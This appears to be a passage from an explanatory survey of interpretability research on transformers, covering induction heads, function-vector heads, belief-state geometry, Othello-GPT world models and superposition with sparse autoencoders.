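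One paragraph of text is weak evidence, so Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. These sequences have no grammar or familiar phrases to help, but the heads still attended to the right positions. They then checked the weights. If the account is right, one product of weight matrices should match tokens with themselves, and another should make tokens raise their own scores. Both products should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head. Elhage and colleagues accept that positive eigenvalues do not strictly prove copying.

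They later found a bug in the code that had measured the connections. The link to the previous-token head was still there after they fixed it, but two of the induction heads also used another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the kind of connection an induction head needs and to filter out other kinds, which made the model look simpler than it was.

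### From a circuit to a hypothesis

Nobody could read the weights of a large model with MLP layers in this way, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token. They proposed that these heads, some of which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in models of every size.

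Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This is broader than the term's usual meaning, which is improving at a task from examples in the prompt. They measured it in checkpoints (copies saved during training) of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights.

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models did not form induction heads and developed little in-context learning. After the jump, models were better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting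 the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. This evidence is correlational. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The large models also had only about 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so the timing of their changes is less precise.

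**Changing the architecture.** Olsson and colleagues altered some small models so that the key at position j became

s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1)

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" already contains the previous token, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. If induction heads drive the jump, one-layer models should now have one, and two-layer models should have it sooner. Both predictions held. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains what this adds to ablation: removing a head from a finished model can show that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. The smeared key would also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token, though, and Olsson and colleagues tried it only in models with one or two layers.

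In small attention-only models, ablations showed that induction heads were responsible for almost all of the in-context learning. Removing them also lowered the in-context learning score in small models with MLP layers, but the size of that drop is harder to interpret because the MLP and attention layers interact. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models.

In the largest model studied, some heads that met the definition did more than copy. One followed the same sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

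Olsson and colleagues also argued that the mechanism itself must improve predictions wherever text repeats, and that large models resemble small ones in every measurement they took. They graded all six arguments, and for the strong claim, that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning, the grades were:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
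| Timing | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Abstract behaviour | none | none | plausibility |
| Known mechanism | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Resemblance to small models | none | none | analogy |

The argument that the claim holds for large models rests on timing and on their resemblance to small ones, but a puzzle the paper itself raises makes the resemblance weaker evidence. After the jump, the score stays at about 0.4 throughout training, both for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion weights. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so they start from a lower loss at the 50th token, and further improvement is presumably harder. Large and small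 models could therefore be reaching the same score by different means.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened throughout training to find out what the jump depends on. They gave two-layer attention-only transformers sequences containing two pictures of written characters, each with a label, followed by a third picture showing one of those characters again. The model had to supply the matching label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not solve the task by memorising them. At first it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

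The trained model had more induction heads than it needed. Its accuracy was about 98% with only its strongest second-layer head switched on, and about the same with only that head switched off. Switching off any other single head made almost no difference. Someone who tested heads one at a time this way might therefore conclude that most of them did nothing, although several could do much of the task alone. Singh and colleagues also trained models with just one working second-layer head. Each learned the task, but later than the full model did, so the extra heads had sped up learning.

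To explain the jump itself, they used *clamping*, which means fixing chosen activations from the start of training at the values a working circuit would produce and letting the rest of the network learn. When they supplied perfect attention to the previous token, the jump looked much the same. When they supplied everything the first layer contributes, it was sharper, lasting about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly, with no jump, when the network only had to learn to copy the label, and almost smoothly when it only had to learn to match queries with keys.

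They concluded that three parts have to develop together: passing the previous token forward, matching and copying. A toy calculation shows why this produces a jump. Suppose each part has a strength, a, b or c, and the output is their product, which should be 1. With a squared-error loss, the push on a is (1 − abc) × bc. If all three strengths start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, ninety times as strong. Improving one part barely reduces the loss while the others are weak, so progress is slow until all three have grown a little, and then it is fast.

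Singh and colleagues could then explain why the jump came later when the data had more kinds of character or more labels. More kinds of character made only matching slower to learn, and more labels slowed only copying, which earlier work had mostly treated as the easy part.

A later paper, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), is also consistent with slow growth behind the sudden change. It traced which training samples most influenced the formation of induction heads in language models. These samples were spread evenly over training. When the researchers moved influential samples from earlier or later stages into the window where the heads emerge, those samples also helped the heads form. The heads kept developing even when they masked 95% of the samples in that window. So the sudden change doesn't seem to need a burst of special data at the right moment.

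Mathematical work has mostly studied simpler settings. Reddy's 2023 account tracked quantities inside the network during training, much as Nanda and colleagues did for grokking. Singh and colleagues regard Reddy's evidence as correlational. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Bietti and colleagues showed how an induction head can emerge after three steps of gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights. Nichani and colleagues showed that simplified two-layer transformers can learn in stages to continue Markov chains, random sequences in which each item depends only on those just before it. The 2025 paper adds that induction heads emerge later when contexts are longer. This may help explain why in-context learning develops more readily from "bursty" data, in which related items cluster close together.

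These theories explain attention under particular assumptions about the data, and *Unveiling Induction Heads*, itself a theoretical paper, notes that the contribution of a transformer's other parts remains unclear. Even in very small models, nobody can reliably predict which heads will form the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes transformers with three layers and one head per layer, where an induction circuit could use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Which pair formed the circuit did not depend simply on which had the largest starting weights.

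### Learning from examples in larger models

The claim about large models still lacked ablations. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran them on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and compared induction heads with another candidate mechanism.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) describes the rival, heads whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find them, researchers record each head's average output on prompts that give examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and insert a head's recorded average. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head is a *function-vector head*. In GPT-J, an open language model, some but not all of the heads with a large effect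 were induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads that scored highest as induction heads with the 2% that scored highest as function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads in one group usually scored higher than most other heads on the test for the other group. Ablating "induction heads" could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

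They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads left accuracy about the same as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads clearly reduced accuracy, and the gap between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

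On the older measure, however, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads from the larger models had more effect than removing function-vector heads, although this gap shrank as the models got larger. So Olsson and colleagues had evidence about one kind of in-context learning, and many readers applied it to another. In the smallest models, neither ablation affected the older measure much more than removing random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with the strong results Olsson and colleagues found in their smallest models.

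Part of Yin and Steinhardt's main result follows from how they picked the heads. They chose function-vector heads for their effect on tasks with examples, and induction heads for where they attend in random text. Although they used different tasks for choosing and for testing, heads selected for raising accuracy on tasks with examples have an advantage when the test measures accuracy on such tasks. This advantage cannot easily explain why removing induction heads did so little in the larger models.

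The kind of task also matters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations on synthetic token sequences that models had to learn to predict from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. The sequences contain recurring token patterns, which induction heads are good at predicting, and the random-head control does not rule out a role for function-vector heads. Still, induction heads are essential for some in-context learning in models of this size. The hypothesis that they account for most in-context learning in all language models has not held up for learning tasks from examples.

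### Leftovers of training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined checkpoints from seven models in the Pythia family. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, then gradually stopped. They never saw a head change in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

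They suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads that helps the model learn the more complex mechanism. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. Alternatively, the heads that change may do both jobs, with the function-vector job weakening the measured signs of induction. If so, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them did considerable damage.

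Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, warned in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) against explaining a trained network without considering how it developed. Some structures may be left over from an earlier stage when they were useful, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects that never had a use. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of units in image networks that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these units from developing during training, even though the units look essential.

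Saphra does not think that ablating the finished model is enough to establish what a unit does, because the unit may interact with so much of the network that disturbing it causes unrelated damage. If a structure produces an ability, the two should arise together, so she recommends repeating an analysis at several checkpoints. She also recommends comparing training runs with different random starts to see whether structure and behaviour vary together. She accepts that causal claims still require interventions, and that some simple claims about what a unit responds to can be made without studying training.

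The induction-head studies support her advice about checkpoints, but they contain few clear examples of leftovers from training. In larger models, induction heads look like leftovers if one tests only learning from examples, but they still help predict later tokens in long texts. The spare heads in Singh and colleagues' models are closer to her description, because they made learning faster and the finished model could do without almost any one of them. But they could also take over when the strongest head was removed. Removing a single head cannot distinguish a leftover from a backup, and the researchers found the difference only by switching off all the other heads in the layer.

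*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction behaviour appeared early in three models with about a billion weights, at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B. Most of the heads that carried it at the end of training had appeared within about the first 1% of training. Other heads, including some of the dominant ones, also carried it at first but later lost the pattern. Someone who looked only at the finished models would correctly identify induction heads, but would miss some of the heads that were responsible when the ability first appeared.

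None of this establishes whether models need induction heads to develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this by removing induction heads during training, which clamping could do. If function-vector heads still formed at the usual point in training, their early resemblance to induction heads would be incidental. If they formed late or not at all, induction heads would have contributed to an ability that no longer depends on them, and ablating heads in the finished model could not reveal that. The experiment would have to be much larger than Singh and colleagues' work with pictures, because function-vector heads were very weak in the Pythia model with 70 million weights.

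## Hidden processes and the game of Othello: predicting an internal state before looking

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used computational mechanics, which studies the limits of prediction, to work out what shape a network's activations should have. They then trained a network to check whether its activations had that shape. The researchers who studied modular addition and induction heads started instead by reverse engineering trained networks.

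### What a good predictor has to keep track of

A hidden Markov process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the observer has to work out how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are the observer's *belief*.

Take a process with two hidden states and two symbols, A and B. Each symbol has a matrix, whose entries give the probability of emitting that symbol and moving to each state:

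| | A, to state 1 | A, to state 2 | B, to state 1 | B, to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| From state 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The observer updates the belief by multiplying it by the matrix for the observed symbol and rescaling the result so its entries sum to 1. Suppose the belief is (0.5, 0.5) and the observer sees A. The first entry becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 and the second becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. Dividing both by their sum, 0.45, gives about (0.78, 0.22). If B comes next, the same steps with B's matrix give about (0.30, 0.70).

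Two beliefs can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next symbol. One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position and sees 01 can be sure that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers should give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who kept only the next-digit probabilities would lose information needed to predict the digit after that.

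A recurrent network carries only its current state forward, so it must keep the whole belief to predict as well as possible. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols at every position, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis. They also predicted that a linear fit would be enough to read the belief from the residual stream, although the theory does not guarantee this. Someone had already built a transformer by hand that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

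### A fractal in the residual stream

The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the letter that belongs to its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter shifts all the possible beliefs towards one corner and so maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this for every sequence of letters produces a fractal.

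Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter. For every possible input, they recorded the model's final residual stream, a list of 64 numbers. They then used linear regression to find the flat slice of this 64-dimensional space that best matched the computed beliefs. The slice contained the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical miss of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

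Regression on 64 numbers can produce patterns by accident, so they fitted it to 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest, where the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training as the network's predictions improved.

In both Mess3 and the two-state example, a linear fit cannot show whether a network represents the belief or only the probabilities for the next symbol. With two states, if p is the belief in state 1, the next symbol is A with probability 0.2 + 0.5p, so each number can be calculated from the other.

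A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-digit prediction. Distances between beliefs in the network's activations closely matched distances between the computed beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This is better evidence that the network represents more than its next prediction. It is also a looser test, because Shai and colleagues found the predicted arrangement in no single layer, only in a regression on all the layers together, which has more freedom to fit.

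These experiments showed that the beliefs could be read from the network. Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether the network used them to do Bayesian updating, or which circuit might do it.

### From the shape to the steps

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the steps by taking apart single-layer transformers. Exact updating goes through the letters one at a time, but an attention head handles all the earlier letters at once and adds up their contributions. After the attention step, the activations formed a different fractal from the one the theory of beliefs predicts. The MLP step then turned this fractal into the predicted one.

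The attention head used a simple approximation. For each letter, it added an arrow pointing towards that letter's corner of the triangle, giving less weight to letters further back. In effect, it started from the average belief and added the correction implied by each letter alone. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, it stays put with probability 1 − 2x. Each step therefore multiplies the lead of one state over another by the difference, 1 − 3x, so a letter n steps back should count (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as much as the current one.

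The table compares this approximation with exact updating on a run of As. It uses x = 0.15, one of the settings Piotrowski and colleagues studied, where each state emits its own letter 60% of the time.

| Letters so far | Exact belief in A's state | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AAA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A long run of As | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence, and the MLP step has to correct this error. Piotrowski and colleagues described the correction as a smooth warping of the triangle but could not explain how the MLP computes it. Their formula for the attention step was also less accurate when the letters were very informative about the hidden state.

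It did produce a new prediction about how many attention heads a network needs. If x is above 1/3, the process is less likely to stay in its state than to move to either of the others, so the previous letter is evidence *against* its own state. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the influence of earlier letters should alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be enough. Networks with one head did predict worse and represented the beliefs incompletely. With a second head, the network reached the predicted solution, and the two heads pushed in opposite directions. The theory of optimal prediction does not describe attention heads, and dissecting networks with x = 0.15 would have given no reason to expect a second one.

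### Larger processes and real language models

For anything as complicated as language, a full list of beliefs would need far more numbers than the residual stream has dimensions. Networks could save space by tracking independent parts of the process separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), using five independent processes with three states each. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so a joint belief has 242 free numbers, while five separate beliefs have two each, or ten in total. The researchers merged the five outputs into one vocabulary of 432 symbols, with nothing to mark the parts.

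The trained network's activations ended up in about ten dimensions, even in a version with room for all 242. When the researchers made the parts depend on each other, so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy, networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later. The belief about each part was again interchangeable with that part's next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment tests how networks arrange this information but not whether they look beyond the next symbol.

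Other work has extended the theory to more kinds of networks and processes. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the predicted shapes in recurrent networks as well as transformers, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the theory to agents that exchange information.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved closer to real language. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network on the text and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. The fit was moderate (R² = 0.49). A comparison network, trained on text where the direction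 could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the fit came from recognising which direction was active, and only the small remainder seems to come from having learned the ring.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes they had never been trained on. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the beliefs from the activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 in the best layer. For two of the four families of process, the activations gave the beliefs more accurately than next-letter probabilities could.

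This does not mean the models use the beliefs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites networks that encode properties of language their task does not require. Balcells and colleagues' main model typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, even though a probe could read enough information from its activations to do better.

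To test whether the models used the beliefs, Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. When they did this in the later layers, the predictions moved to what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not move them towards the same target. This is good evidence that the models use something in that part of the activations, but it may be only the next-letter probabilities, which are a linear function of the belief and usually change with it. The researchers also changed beliefs in ways that left the next-letter prediction the same. Later layers still carried the change, but the researchers could not establish whether it affected predictions further ahead.

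Such a test could use the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. After the digits 01, a researcher would replace the transformer's belief with the belief that fits 10. The predicted probability of a 0 should stay at 50% for the next digit, but fall from 100% to an average of 25% for the digit after that. The researcher might have to edit several positions, because a transformer can rebuild the original belief from the earlier digits.

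The theory also has a limit that better interventions would not remove. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that researchers cannot tell from an account of the ideal predictor how a network will generalise to sequences they held out of its training.

### A board that the network never received

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as D3, E3. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers hypothesised that Othello-GPT represented the board anyway. Shai and colleagues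 later gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Each position determines the probabilities of all future moves, so the ideal observer's belief corresponds to the board.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes succeeded, and they concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". They then edited the model's activations to encode a different board, and the predicted moves changed to fit that board.

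Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a simpler code, which represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes can decode this accurately. The code suits the task because the same rules then apply on every turn.

Linear probes for black and white struggled because a disc's color depends on the product of two numbers. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when their product is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add the two numbers but not multiply them, while a nonlinear probe can learn the product. So Li and colleagues found nonlinearity because they had probed for black and white, and their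 success with nonlinear probes obscured the simpler, linear representation of whose disc it was.

The simpler code also made the network easier to control. Adding a direction that means "mine" to the representation of an empty square made the network predict moves as if a disc were there.

### One board, many local rules

None of this explains how the network computes the board state. It has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot replay the game one move per layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe could read the board even from a single-layer version.

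*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. The network may carry out these steps with many narrow rules rather than a general procedure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, who described the network's computations as "bags of heuristics". One such rule might be "if the player moves to D3 while D4 holds an opponent's disc and D5 holds one of the player's own, then D4 changes hands". Enough rules like this would give the right board in most games.

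Rare positions could show whether the model uses a large collection of local rules or a general procedure that follows each line of discs to its end. If few training games contain a move that flips a long line of discs in a particular place, the general procedure should still work there, while a collection of rules should fail wherever a rule is missing. Probing cannot distinguish the two because both produce the same board in ordinary games, and editing the board cannot because it bypasses the computation that produced it.

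### Good predictions without the expected world model

Vafa and colleagues raised a more serious objection about what networks learn from predicting sequences in general. They tested how a trained network learns new tasks and did not read its activations. If the network has learned the board, what it learns from a little further training on a question about the board should carry over to other games that reach the same position.

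The researchers gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of games, and looked at its answers for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. One score measured whether games that reach the same board received the same answer, and a second measured whether games that reach different boards received different answers. For both scores, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

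| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| First trained to predict Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict moves did not help the transformer treat games with the same board alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Four other kinds of network got better at treating such games alike after learning to predict moves, but they also got worse at telling boards apart.

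The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the correct ones, so it had still recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move.

They ran a similar experiment on planetary motion. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Its predictions were poor. When an algorithm searched for a formula to fit them, it found a different law for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same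 algorithm found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The planetary result is less damaging than it looks, because some of the transformer's errors could come from a lack of information. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained little information about that mass, which the transformer needed to calculate the force. The comparison model did not have this problem. The Othello result is harder to dismiss because the list of moves completely determines the board.

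The main evidence on the other side came four months earlier, in Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without labelled examples. They also found that different models had learned similar board features. They considered this much stronger support for a world model than earlier work had given. But this evidence concerns what the networks represent, and Vafa and colleagues object that a network can contain many readable variables without relying on them.

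The editing experiments are a better answer, since they show that Othello-GPT relies on its internal board when it predicts moves. They do not show that a network can also draw on the board when it learns something else, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

Shai and colleagues' process with two random digits suggests how this might happen. In that network, the layers taken together kept distinctions that didn't affect the next digit, but the last layer lost them. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves likewise differ in ways that don't affect which moves are legal next. If the network drops these differences before its last layer, training on a new task starts from an output that no longer distinguishes the boards. One could test this by attaching the new task's output to a middle layer and repeating the comparison with an untrained transformer. If the trained network then did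 better, the board would have already been available. If it still did no better, the board would be useful to the network only for its original task, even if a probe could read it clearly.

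## The cat-and-car neuron: a hypothesis that guided a field and was reopened

Shai and colleagues stated their hypothesis about beliefs and tested it in the same paper, but superposition took much longer to get a direct test. The idea goes back to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reverse engineered InceptionV1, a 2014 model that recognises objects in photographs. One of its neurons (the usual name for a network's units) responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition was one explanation for such neurons, and the field later built its main tools around it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron.

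### Two explanations for one neuron

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several things with no obvious connection. The term describes this observation but doesn't explain why a single neuron responds to all of them.

One explanation is generalisation. Cat faces and car fronts may have something in common that is useful to the network, even if people don't notice it. The other is superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. Cammarata says he helped to propose both, and that the field bet on superposition. AISafety.info's beginners' introduction, *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the usual reading, which is that cats and cars had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to represent both.

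Which explanation is right affects how researchers should work. If neurons group related things, researchers can study them directly and look for the connection. But if neurons hold arbitrary mixtures, many other mixtures would have served the network equally well, so researchers learn little from what a neuron responds to and have to separate the mixtures first.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show superposition. A car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 connected strongly to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it from their combined activity.

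### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a network can learn to store features this way. Their toy network receives a list of feature values x, squeezes it into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. With five features and two dimensions, multiplying by W turns five numbers into two, and multiplying by Wᵀ (the same table with its rows and columns swapped) turns the two back into five. The offset b is another set of numbers that training adjusts.

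Each column of W is an arrow in a plane. Five arrows can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart, but they cannot all be at right angles to each other. If the arrows have length 1, each entry of WᵀW is the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours.

Suppose feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0. Before the offset, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative numbers, and an offset of −0.31 removes the interference from the neighbours. The offset also lowers the correct output to 0.69, but the network can fix this by making its arrows about 20% longer. The interference then grows to 0.45, so the offset has to be −0.45. With these settings, the network gives the following outputs:

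| Features that are on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly. When two neighbouring features are on, it identifies both but outputs values that are too large. When features 1 and 3 are on, it recovers neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is off.

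How much these errors matter depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on together for about 0.1% of inputs. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the other three would lose something on about 3% of inputs, so the pentagon causes errors on far fewer inputs when features are rare. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on together for 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would usually be wrong. The trained toy networks followed this pattern. When features were common, the networks kept only the two most important ones. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues made the features rarer, the networks stored four in opposite pairs and then all five in a pentagon.

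Each of the pentagon's two dimensions responds to several features, much as the InceptionV1 neuron does. But the toy model shows only that ordinary training can produce superposition when the data contain more features than the network has dimensions and the features are rarely active together. The researchers built the data from independent features, so they knew the full list. Nobody has such a list for photographs, and the toy model doesn't show that "cat face" and "car front" are separate, unrelated features to InceptionV1. The pentagon's dimensions also have no ReLU of their own, which makes them more like a transformer's residual stream than its neurons.

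Later theory also leaves the question about real networks open. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that the world consists of distinct, rarely active variables and that neurons cannot have negative activity. It proves that the best code then gives each variable its own neuron. But when there are too few neurons, the best code spreads variables across them. Whether a real network should have clean or mixed neurons therefore depends on how many variables it needs to represent, and nobody knows how to count those in advance.

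### How the hypothesis became a method

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder might be able to pull them apart. It turns a list of activations a into a much longer list of features f, then rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

rebuilt a = Df

E and D are tables of weights, and c is an offset. Training reduces the squared difference between a and its rebuilt version, plus a penalty on the sum of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. Each column of D is a direction in the activations, and researchers name it after looking at the texts that activate its feature.

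Anthropic (2023) used this method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. To justify the effort, it cited the cat-and-car neuron and argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The autoencoder found thousands of features, many of them easy to name. In 2024, Anthropic's journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, reported scaling the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and explicitly based the approach on the superposition hypothesis. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to the early layers of the original image model and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set earlier researchers had identified among the neurons.

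These successes made superposition more believable, but they are weak evidence for it. A sparse autoencoder's penalty forces it to use a small number of active features, so it will find such features in any activations that a few directions can approximate, whether or not the network uses those directions. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions another assumption behind the method, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe everything the model does.

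Harder tests gave disappointing results. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations generalised better than probes built from autoencoder features, and the team afterwards gave autoencoders a lower priority. The result is damaging because linear probes need little compute and do not depend on any assumption about superposition.

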